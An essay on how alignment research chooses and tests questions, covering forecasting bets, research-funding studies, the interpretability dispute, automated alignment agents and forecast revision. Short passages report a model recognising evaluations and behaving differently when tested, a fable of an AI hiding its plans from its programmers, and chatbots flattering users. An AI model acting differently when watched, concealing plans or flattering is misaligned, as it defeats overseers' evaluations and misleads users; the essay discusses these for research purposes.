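In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. The probability on Manifold jumped to 93%.

Traders there had already spent part of the year arguing about the wording. They disagreed about whether a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems should count if a company could show that its new model had never seen them. Some thought it should, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Others quoted the condition that the AI must exist before the contest. Christiano said that only the 2025 contest could now settle the bet. The two forecasters trusted each other and had a written procedure, but people still needed one of them to explain what the bet meant. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour in December,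 and Christiano confirmed the result. A commenter on the original post said they had by then lost track of the underlying disagreement.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals revealed little about what AI could do. On the difficulty scale Epoch used, Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated five of the problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50, a level only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. By May, a Google model had solved a problem rated 30 at a comparable American contest, and Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 the year before. So the five easier problems were already within reach of AI, and no AI could solve the sixth. Epoch did see an advance in reliability, since each company's model had only one attempt and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

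Yudkowsky won his bit. But the unsolved problem was the hardest one under Christiano's rule, so the 2025 contest supported Christiano on the point where he had been most confident. He got no credit for this because Yudkowsky had never given a number for it.

The medals were also less surprising than the bet had assumed. By April 2024, researchers had a system that solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, more than the average gold medallist. A gold medal was big news compared with what people knew in early 2022, but a modest step from what they knew in June 2025. Anyone paying attention should have made most of Christiano's announced update before the medals that were supposed to trigger it.

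### Experiments on searching

The Olympiad bet is a single case of forecasters choosing a question. Economists have studied how groups choose where to search, using much larger samples. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that accurate information can make sensible people search worse.

In their model, people choose among projects over two rounds, and nobody knows a project's value until somebody tries it. After the first round, everyone sees what each tried project was worth, and any number of people can then pick the best one. For example, five people might choose among five projects, each with a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6, and a 20% chance of being worth 15. An untried project is worth 3.6 on average (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15). With no other information, the five people each try a different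 project and then all move to the best one. There is a 67% chance that at least one project is worth 15, and the best is worth about 11 on average. Each person can therefore expect 14.6 over the two rounds (3.6 + 11).

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that a particular project is worth 6. Anyone who tries an unknown project instead gives up 2.4 on average in the first round for a 20% chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second. That chance is worth only 1.8 to them. Exploring would also help the other four, but the person who explores gets no reward for that. So all five take the known project twice and earn 12 each, and nobody finds a project worth 15.

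Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this online with 180 participants, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of hiding a more valuable ruby, and a 20% chance of hiding a diamond, the most valuable gem. Showing groups the location of a ruby before they started cut their earnings by about 5%, the share of unknown mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points, and their chance of finding a diamond, when there was one, by 56%. Showing them the location of a topaz made no significant difference.

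The same economists then studied the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease and a gene called APOA1. Others followed it up for years, and the real cause, a different gene, was identified only in 1999. Gardner syndrome had received a similar number of papers, but early work on it had turned up nothing promising, so researchers searched widely and found its cause in 1991. Across thousands of diseases, those with a promising but second-rate gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak leads. For the average disease, the promising lead delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years.

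Scientists don't choose promising genes at random, so the economists also used variation in whether humans share a gene with laboratory mice, which has little to do with the gene's importance. Shared genes are cheaper to study, and researchers tend to look at them first. The result held up. This is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, but a model, an experiment and field data all support its conclusion, and most claims about the direction of research have less support than that.

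In alignment research, the ruby would be a problem that has a good benchmark and is worth solving, but matters less than some problem nobody can measure. Such a problem does harm only if it is good enough to tempt researchers but is not the best one to work on. Someone who thinks conceptual work is basically irrelevant would say that the measurable problems happen to be the most important ones, and the gene study can't show otherwise. The temptation to stay with the ruby should be stronger in alignment research than in the game, because a player who tries an unknown mountain finds out what is in it at the end of the round, while a conceptual researcher may not find out for decades.

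Competition reduced the effect. When a gem lost its value if more than three players chose it, showing the ruby no longer lowered earnings, though the groups still explored less. When only one player could profit from each gem, the effect disappeared. Alignment researchers who expect little credit for joining a crowded topic might therefore spread out on their own. But later work can still earn substantial credit in science. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite a finding that follow-up projects get about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first.

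A related danger is that scientists copy whoever seems to be succeeding. In the computer simulations in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), this copying made communities do worse on complex problems. When people can't reliably tell good theories from bad ones, they learn most by trying unfamiliar ones, but they first have to realise how unreliable their judgment is. Copying success might do better where avoiding failures matters more than finding one excellent solution. Parts of AI safety may be like that, since a company that deploys a thousand AI systems needs all of them to behave safely. The simulations' results depend on their builders' assumptions, so they make the mechanism plausible but don't show how common it is.

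### Funders who can wait

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that the funding would have ended if he hadn't had strong data by the time the grant came up for renewal. Four years later the reviewers told him they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work.

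Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) open *Incentives and Creativity* with this story, then ask whether it is typical. They compared two ways of funding biologists. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, funded a specific project with defined deliverables, and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) instead chose people and let them change direction. It appointed them for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and reviewed them leniently the first time. According to MIT News, they followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared their work up to 2006 with that of 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a prestigious NIH award.

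The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the prizewinners, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. They took up newer topics, judging by the keywords on their papers. This is what you would expect if they had started taking bigger risks, and the extra poorly cited papers make it harder to argue that HHMI had simply picked rising stars.

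The comparison is still not an experiment, because HHMI chose its scientists and the economists could match them with similar people only as well as the records allowed. HHMI scientists also had prestige and other advantages, which could explain some of the gap.

The NIH didn't ask anyone for probabilities, but an alignment researcher who must point to a prediction that came true this year is in roughly the position of a biologist who needs strong data within three years. The HHMI scientists' work was still checked, though. Their experiments worked or failed, journals reviewed their papers, and HHMI's second review was much stricter than its first. The study gives good reason to ask researchers for results later, but it doesn't show what happens when results can never be checked.

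### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside AI models. Their work is empirical, so it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, but in late 2025 they argued in public about how soon they should have to show that it is valuable.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team would now choose a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of very powerful AI go well, and then a *proxy task* that researchers can measure on today's models to track progress towards that goal. A good proxy task is one where success would make you believe you were closer to the goal. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a proxy task that confirms what they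 think they have learned. If they can't find one, they move on.

The team's main evidence was its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations into many separate features that people can understand. The team spent much of 2024 on them. For a long time it judged progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activations. Researchers kept improving that accuracy, but nobody could say how high it had to be or what a given improvement meant. The team learned much more by testing a prediction that, if the features really captured meaning, a classifier built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data. Mostly, it did not cope better. The method was useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

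In this episode, the accuracy number was easy to measure but gave little information about the goal. A prediction about something that mattered led the researchers to stop relying on that number. So although a demand for predictions can cause a drift towards easy measurements, it can also correct one, provided somebody picks the prediction for its relevance.

The team recognized that researchers who work too hard at a proxy task can learn its quirks instead of solving the real problem. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly tells itself to lie. Such a detector would score very well on a benchmark but fail against serious deception. But the team also says that in some areas the best available proxy tasks are extremely limited, and that it is usually best to wait there until models improve. That policy deliberately accepts the streetlight effect, the tendency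 to study what is easiest to check, on the grounds that those areas lack good proxy tasks for now.

Richard Ngo, who had pressed Yudkowsky for successful predictions four years earlier, objected to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in its comments. He thought that asking how research will have an impact, and expecting it to pay off within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could hardly have said beforehand how understanding motion or evolution would change the world. He also complained that large parts of the field no longer aspired to solve misalignment, though he exempted Nanda's team from the worst of this criticism.

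This doesn't contradict what he had asked of Yudkowsky, who was making a very confident claim, whereas someone who is still exploring hasn't claimed anything yet.

Ngo's historical examples are weaker than they look. We remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and we have forgotten most of the people who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing. A commenter replied that some people simply believe small steps can greatly reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of the world's progress happens that way. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven AI research, and so had helped to create the danger. Ngo answered that AI researchers had originally tried to understand thinking, but put this aside with the rise of deep learning in favour of scores that were easier to read. He admitted that it is easy to fit such stories to the past, and suggested testing his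 by checking whether early critics had often dismissed deep learning because it explained nothing about thinking. He suspected that they had, but hadn't looked it up.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself. He thinks future AI will probably look very different from today's, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. He argues that if you fix a model without knowing why the fix worked, you won't know when it will stop working. He compared fixing a model this way to repairing broken software by changing settings until the problem goes away.

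Gao claimed that ambitious work has surprisingly good feedback, and he didn't ask for it to be exempt from checking. Researchers can test an explanation of part of a network by replacing that part with what the explanation predicts and seeing whether the network still works. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen of a network's attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it trains special models to do so.

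Gao also described a problem with incentives. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Progress means moving to stricter tests, but a paper that explains an old result more rigorously looks no more impressive than the original, and nobody wants to write it. This is a subtler form of the drift, because researchers keep the topic but choose an easier test of it. Gao's remedy is for the field to value rigour more.

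One critic doubted that anyone can fully understand a system as detailed as a modern AI, and asked why a more modest aim should still count as ambitious, but liked most of the research and wanted it to continue. Others thought the two companies' different approaches were healthy. The dispute is mostly about how many people should do each kind of work, and neither side wants research that nobody can check.

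### AI systems that need a score

The argument becomes more urgent when AI systems do the research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described AI agents that had worked on the well-specified problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers.

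In August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. They explained their choice by saying that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI, but that "luckily" many alignment failures already have public benchmarks. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the starting model's score and a perfect score it closed. For example, a training method that raises a model from 60 to 94 out of 100 closes 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85%.

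The agents achieved that result on deception, where human researchers closed 20% of the gap. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods also worked on unseen benchmarks, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These are sensible checks against a method that only learns the quirks of one test. But the agents succeeded by repeatedly testing and improving their ideas, which a researcher can't do with a question that has no score.

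People who worry about this expect the training itself to make AI neglect conceptual questions, not just get to them later. Companies improve AI systems by rewarding good results, which requires someone who can recognise them. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, one critic imagined asking an AI whether an analysis is missing a key idea. A person can usually check a missing idea that the AI names, but nobody can check its claim that nothing is missing. So a company can train an AI to find flaws that people will recognise, but has no way to reward it for being thorough. The critic said he already had this problem with chatbots, which praised his models and failed to mention that he was confused about something.

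Carlsmith replied that other fields have the same difficulty. A company that asks an AI for a better network design can test whatever the AI suggests, but it can't be sure the AI hasn't missed a better one. He added that ordinary science also needs some conceptual thinking, so companies have commercial reasons to make AI good at it. The critic roughly agreed with this last point, and thought that if present methods didn't make AI good at conceptual work, they wouldn't make it very good at ordinary science.

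Recent results weaken that view somewhat, because AI agents already beat people at well-specified research problems, but nobody has shown that they can do conceptual work. The gap may close later, but for now agents add a great deal only to the well-specified side of the field. Suppose alignment researchers produce 50 useful results a year, ten of them conceptual, and agents multiply the other forty by ten. Conceptual work falls from 20% of the total to about 2%, even though there is as much of it as before. This shift does no harm by itself, and it even gives people a reason to move to questions that agents can't answer. It would do harm if funders and newcomers moved to the areas with the most results, or if a company assumed that solving ten benchmarks meant it had solved alignment.

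### What the light is good for

Research on problems that can be checked soon does produce findings. In the same discussion, another commenter argued that such findings are how science gets rid of bad ideas. Scientists who see the truth early from hints gather more and more direct evidence until the others have to give in. On this account, philosophers can't do this to each other, so their bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them may end up choosing who gets hired. A field that protected its uncheckable questions from all pressure for testable predictions could easily fill up with confident people who are wrong.

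Work on current models has also informed the conceptual questions. Yudkowsky's parable of the Ponzi scheme relied on models clever enough to see what people wanted and show it to them. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. Nanda's team reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and that it misbehaved about 8% of the time when researchers altered its activations to suppress this. A worry that people could once only argue about now has a measured example and a partial remedy. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that researchers were starting to see real-life examples of problems they had expected to arise eventually.

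The best argument for waiting is that conceptual questions may tend to become checkable as models improve. If they do, a researcher who leaves one alone today loses little, and may answer it in a month once suitable models exist. Deceptive alignment, Carlsmith's example, became checkable this way. But waiting fails for any question that becomes checkable only when it is too late to use the answer, and MIRI's researchers say they are working on such questions. Nobody can tell from the questions that have already become checkable how many of the rest will become checkable too late.

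## Does a public forecast make its author slower to change their mind?

Publishing a forecast may make a researcher reluctant to revise it. They may want to appear sure of their views. They may have to defend the forecast to critics and persuade themselves in the process. Or they may fear that journalists and opponents will report any revision as a failure.

Economists and psychologists have run experiments on the wish to look consistent and on the effects of having to defend a view. There seem to be no experiments on fear of bad press, only individual cases. Someone who doesn't change a forecast may be right not to, so evidence of lock-in has to show that people revise their views less than the facts warrant.

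### Looking consistent

People reward consistency when they know little else about someone. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, asked 64 students to estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, and told them that the number was the same in both. Another 32 students each chose between two of these estimators for a further task, and earned more if the one they chose did it accurately. They knew only how far apart each person's two estimates were. Three quarters of them picked the person with the smaller gap.

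The estimators, who earned €10 if someone chose them, anticipated this. Their two estimates differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 among 72 students who did the same counting without anyone choosing among them. In the second group, people with more consistent estimates also tended to be more accurate, so the choosers' rule was sensible. But there was no such link among the estimators who knew somebody would be looking. An audience that respects forecasters for never changing their minds may therefore learn nothing from their consistency.

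Falk and Zimmermann explain this with a model in which some people know the right answer from the start and others are unsure. Those who know never change their answer, so onlookers infer that anyone who does was unsure. Suppose a share α of people know the answer, and β is how much someone minds being thought unsure, compared with the value of being right. If an unsure person now gives their first answer a probability *l* below one half, switching raises their chance of being right by 1 − 2*l*. Sticking preserves a reputation worth αβ, so they will stick whenever αβ is at least 1 − 2*l*.

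When α is 0.5 and *l* is 0.4, switching is worth only 0.2, so anyone whose β is at least 0.4 will keep an answer they no longer believe. If their confidence in the answer falls to *l* = 0.1, switching is worth 0.8, and only people whose β is at least 1.6 will keep it. Concern for reputation therefore prevents small corrections more easily than large ones.

In another of their experiments, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. About half wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded. They then learned that an earlier group had guessed 2,615 on average and that such averages are often close to the truth, and they could revise their estimates. The others looked at the bowl for about as long but estimated only after getting the same information. Those who had already written down an estimate gave final answers further from the earlier group's average, and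 earned less.

Nobody in the bowl experiment was competing for a job, so wanting to impress an employer can't explain the result. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, attribute the loss of accuracy to an internal desire to act consistently. If they are right, a researcher who writes a forecast in a private notebook could be affected too, and publishing it would only strengthen the effect.

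### Defending a stated view

Tetlock studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify your views, long before he ran forecasting tournaments. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, on tape. In each group, some people wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others wrote them down afterwards.

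Trained scorers then rated the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, and someone torn between disgust at some crimes and worry about executing the innocent scored 3. To score 5, people had to explain how such considerations relate to each other.

Among people who wrote before taking a position, those who expected to talk with a stranger of unknown views averaged 2.05 for the complexity of their thinking, against 1.56 for those who expected no conversation. Among people who took a position first, expecting to talk with such a stranger lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39. The average was 1.32 for those who expected a liberal and 1.47 for those who expected a conservative. Taking a position first made no significant difference to people who expected no conversation, so thinking became simpler only when people had both taken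 a position and expected to discuss it.

These differences are small and near the bottom of the scale, and the experimenters gave nobody new evidence, so we can't tell whether the people who had committed themselves would have refused to change their minds. But those people had mostly been collecting reasons why they were right, which is poor preparation for noticing a mistake.

When people who had not yet taken a position knew the listener's politics, they instead shifted their views towards the listener's, by about half a point or more on a seven-point scale of liberalism. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that such shifts can be temporary, with people returning to their earlier views once the audience has gone. An alignment researcher might drift towards a forum's views before publishing a forecast and become slower to change their mind afterwards.

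Having to justify their views to others doesn't always make people defensive. A National Academies review cites studies in which it made people's probabilities more accurate and made them take contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which it made them invest more in losing projects. The 1989 results suggest that timing explains part of the difference. People think more carefully if they know, before settling on an answer, that they will have to explain it. Critics of conceptual alignment research usually ask for predictions after a theory has been published, when its author is more likely to respond by defending it.

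### Analysts who miss

The best field evidence comes from stock analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings and revise them through the year. Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, followed 6,202 analysts from 1990 to 2008 to see how they revised their full-year forecast for a company after their quarterly forecast had departed from the consensus in the wrong direction. For example, an analyst might forecast quarterly earnings of $1.10 a share when most analysts expect $1.00, and the company then reports $0.90.

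The study compared 130,499 pairs of forecasts made before and after a quarterly announcement, controlling for the size of each analyst's error. For every extra ten cents of surprise, an analyst whose earlier forecast matched the consensus moved the year's forecast by 5.7 cents in the direction of the news. An analyst whose earlier forecast was one standard deviation from the consensus, on the side the news contradicted, moved it by 3.8 cents, about a third less. Years of experience made no significant difference.

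The stubborn analysts might have known something the others didn't, so Beshears and Milkman recalculated those analysts' forecasts without the stubbornness. The recalculated forecasts were more accurate. Analysts whose forecasts had strayed in the wrong direction would have been most accurate if they had responded slightly more than their colleagues.

Clients did not seem to reward analysts for stubbornness either. Each year, a magazine surveys clients to name the best analysts, and winners tend to be paid more. Analysts who had not won before had about a 4% chance of being named runner-up or better. For those one standard deviation more stubborn than average, the chance was 0.3 percentage points lower. The difference is small, but it runs opposite to the preference of the students who chose between estimators.

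One likely reason for the difference is that the clients could see the earnings reports, while the students had to guess accuracy from consistency. Readers of conceptual alignment research are usually in the students' position, because the outcomes that would show who was right are years away. If that is the reason, they may reward firmness more than investors do.

Beshears and Milkman can't tell why the analysts were slow to revise their forecasts despite getting clear feedback every three months. Some may have been defending their reputations, and others may have put too much weight on their own research or failed to move far enough from an old number. Only the first of these is lock-in in the strict sense.

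### Forecasters who keep moving

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 participants in Tetlock's tournaments who worked alone on 481 geopolitical questions over four years. The average participant made two different forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters made about five and changed it by 11 points at a time.

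People who made small, frequent changes to their forecasts had Brier scores about half a standard deviation better than average, while those who made large, rare changes had scores about half a standard deviation worse. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change had been bigger or smaller. Making the changes 20% to 30% bigger improved the scores by only about 0.3%, so these forecasters as a group hardly underreacted.

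The scoring rules help to explain why. The tournament scored each question every day and carried the last forecast forward until its owner changed it. Suppose you give an event 80% on the first day of a 90-day question, lower this to 40% after 30 days, and the event never happens. Your average score is 0.32. If you had stayed at 80%, it would have been a worse 0.64. Each day you delayed the change would have worsened your score, and nobody asked you to justify it. An alignment researcher who publishes a forecast in an essay has the opposite incentives, because there is no penalty for keeping it before the event resolves, while a revision has to be written up and explained.

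The pattern doesn't prove that small changes make people accurate. Forecasters who began with a good estimate had less to correct, and those who revised often also read more of the news. There is some experimental support, though. The researchers write in Scientific American that they trained a random half of the participants, and that the training both improved accuracy and led to smaller, more frequent changes. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, concern for reputation discourages small corrections first. A change of mind signals weakness in the model because strong types know the answer from the beginning, but nobody knows the answer from the beginning when the question is next year's politics or the arrival of advanced AI.

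### The authors of *AI 2027*

Among alignment forecasters, the clearest test is the record of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. In 2025 they and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that people who speak vaguely are more likely to be right, but that he thought it valuable to work out one specific story, even an unlikely one. When they began writing, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate, meaning the date he thought was as likely to be too early as too late.

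By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their estimates later. They used a new forecasting model to estimate when AI would reach a milestone they call the Automated Coder, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

About three months later, they moved the other way, partly because they had switched to a newer version of METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives mid-2030 for Lifland. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* noted that their timelines were now between their original ones and those of the previous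 quarter. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again, and somewhat more confidence in them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had a reason to defend their famous date, but they abandoned it within a year and later moved partly back towards it, so they seem able to revise a public forecast. They also planned to publish an update every quarter, and subtitled one "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" People who have promised to keep revising their views can change their minds and still look consistent.

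It is harder to say whether the two men moved far enough. The stubborn stock analysts also moved in the right direction, but a third less than their colleagues did. To test for the same effect here, we would need to compare the two men with forecasters who had the same evidence and similar starting views but had never published a date. Both men also come from a group that studies forecasting professionally, so their cases tell us little about a theorist who makes one prediction under pressure.

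Revising did make extra work for them. In January 2026, after news articles about their later dates, they and a colleague published a post subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the post showed that their estimates had shifted gradually rather than dramatically. They also changed their online model to open with Kokotajlo's assumptions instead of Lifland's, to reduce public confusion. Readers had presumably compared the model's later default date with the scenario's timeline, which had been close to Kokotajlo's view, and mistaken a difference between the two forecasters for a change of mind.

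Reporters who treat a later date as a failure also misunderstand how such forecasts work. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance each year that some kind of AI will arrive, their median arrival date is about 6.6 years away. If a year passes without it and they learn nothing else, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the date has moved a year later even though their view of the technology hasn't changed. A forecaster who kept the old date to avoid the headline would be implying that the yearly chance had gone up.

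The only work we can see is writing a post and changing a setting, which two people with an organisation behind them could easily do. It might deter someone with less time or more sensitivity to criticism. Yudkowsky's refusal to publish a probability for catastrophe spares him this kind of coverage, but it also prevents readers from seeing when he changes his mind by 10 or 20 percentage points.

### Dates and frameworks

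A date is probably the easiest kind of forecast to revise. When Kokotajlo moved his median by 18 months, he didn't have to give up his account of why AI is dangerous or what anyone should do about it. A conceptual framework, such as a theory of how training gives AI systems their goals, would be much harder to give up, because its author may have spent ten years on it, raised money for it, and taught it to younger researchers whose own work assumes it is right. We might therefore expect its author to be slower to change their mind. No study seems to have tested this on alignment researchers, so what follows is argument by analogy.

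The analogy comes from research on *escalation of commitment*, the habit of putting more into a failing project because you have already put a lot in. Beshears and Milkman describe a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, in which participants invested more in a project that had done badly if they had started it themselves than if someone else had. They also describe a later study that followed 132 California banks for nine years. Banks tended to write off bad loans after executives left, but writing off loans didn't predict that executives would leave. The people who made the loans were probably slower than their replacements to admit the loans were bad. If researchers treat their frameworks as these executives treated their loans, we should expect a field to drop a framework mainly when its researchers change.

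Within one project, Turner twice revised his forecast about changing a language model's values, but he didn't think that losing a bet about the maze-solving mouse would weaken shard theory much. He may well have been right, since a framework rests on many considerations and one surprising result shouldn't overturn it.

Someone who is 90% confident in a framework gives it odds of 9 to 1. If a prediction fails and the failure favours a rival by 2 to 1, their confidence should fall only to about 82%, but three such independent failures should reduce it to about 53%. A person who still says 90% after that is either locked in or doesn't accept that the failures favoured the rival by that much, and outsiders can't tell which unless the person gave the ratios beforehand.

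But the demand for forecasts may not cause this kind of lock-in. Theorists already commit themselves when they publish a framework and build a career on it, whether or not anyone asks them for a forecast. A forecast adds a smaller commitment, and unlike the framework, it has a date when they will have to compare it with what happened.

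## Do people reinterpret how their predictions turned out?

When a forecast's date arrives, somebody has to decide whether it came true, and its author usually cares about the answer. A theorist who made the forecast to satisfy critics has a reason to count a partial success as a full one, or to argue that a failure wasn't one. If theorists do this, their critics can't use the predictions to find out whether anybody was wrong.

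### How experts explain a miss

For his 2005 book, Tetlock recorded how often political experts made mistakes and how they explained them. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, many experts used the "almost happened" defence, but almost none made the same allowance for rivals whose predictions had also failed.

Other experts said they had made "the right mistake", because it is better to warn of something that doesn't happen than to miss something that does. Tetlock tried adjusting his scoring to give them credit for this, but they still did worse than their colleagues. Some complained that his questions covered too short a period, and that long-term trends would prove them right. But these experts disagreed about what the trends were, so only a few of them could be right. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”*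 quotes a review by the critic Louis Menand, who mentions the familiar excuse about timing and adds that some experts blamed an improbable event.

Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. Tetlock could correct them because he had their original estimates. An essayist who never wrote down a probability can make the same mistake, and no one will be able to show it.

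Tetlock measured how far the experts changed their minds after events surprised them. He divided them into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones. According to Collins, foxes moved about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

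Suppose an expert is 75% sure that a ruling party is popular. She gives the party a 20% chance of losing the next election if she is right and an 80% chance if she is wrong. If the party loses, her confidence should fall to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.20), or about 43%, a drop of 32 percentage points. A typical fox's confidence would drop 19 points, to 56%, and a typical hedgehog's would drop six points, to 69%.

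These experts were promised anonymity in the survey, so fear of public embarrassment doesn't explain much of their behaviour. The result may apply even more strongly to alignment theorists, because many are known for one big idea and they make their claims under their own names. But Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections and economic growth, and nobody has repeated the measurement on people who forecast AI.

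Stubborn forecasters may harm a group's accuracy less than their own. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes tended to cancel out. Open-mindedness also led to errors. When Tetlock split a question about whether Canada would break up into many detailed scenarios, the foxes found so many of them plausible that their probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1. Even after the foxes scaled these down to add up to 1, their forecasts were only as accurate as the hedgehogs'. A field could therefore tolerate some people who hardly ever update, provided they don't all hold the same big idea.

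This behaviour is hard to judge because some explanations for a failed forecast are true. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people often forecast what might happen if a country takes a certain path, "all else equal". Outside a laboratory, all else is never equal, so an expert whose forecast fails can always point to something else that changed.

### What did MIRI say about human values?

The best-known dispute of this kind in AI alignment began in 2023 over GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that followed instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Some people thought this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger of MIRI more optimistic. MIRI's writers replied that they had never doubted that an AI could understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

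Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, thought this reply left something out. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he separated two problems. The first is to obtain an explicit function that scores how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. The second is to get a powerful AI to pursue the outcomes that score well. He claimed that MIRI had once considered both problems hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first.

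Barnett's function has to be something people can use. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its judgement when asked, so a programmer could in principle use its answers to measure how good or bad an outcome is.

Bensinger replied to Barnett's quotations one at a time. They mostly agreed on the words and disagreed about what the words referred to.

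| What MIRI's researchers wrote or said | Barnett's reading | Bensinger's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's story of a wish to get your mother out of a burning building, which a genie grants by throwing her out | It is hard to put everything a person cares about into the wish | It is hard to put it into the AI's goals, even if the AI already believes it |
| Soares's 2016 remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be hard | GPT-4 already extracts preferences well from what people have written | A programmer would have to find the preferences inside the AI's own model of a person and connect them to its goals |
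| Soares's 2017 talk, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room | The broom does what Mickey said instead of what he meant, so stating the goal is a problem in itself | Even a small task is hard to define so that a powerful AI can complete it without doing harm |

Barnett and Bensinger could each point to further support. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions had left out other things he cared about, and that the critical work included designing a good process for learning values, which fits Barnett's reading. Bensinger quoted a fable of Yudkowsky's in which programmers build an AI to produce smiles. The AI talks to them in fluent English and understands them perfectly well, but when it works out that they would object to its plans for their brains, it keeps those plans to itself. MIRI's 2017 technical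 agenda makes the same point by comparing such an AI to people who learn why evolution made sex pleasant and still use contraception.

Bensinger conceded that "value specification" was a confusing name. MIRI had reluctantly adopted it in 2014 for the part of the alignment problem that would remain if you could already get an AI to reliably make as many diamonds as possible. MIRI thought this part was smallish but not trivial. He also disowned some of his early essay "The genie knows but doesn't care", which he had written before he worked at MIRI and which now seemed to him partly wrong or badly expressed.

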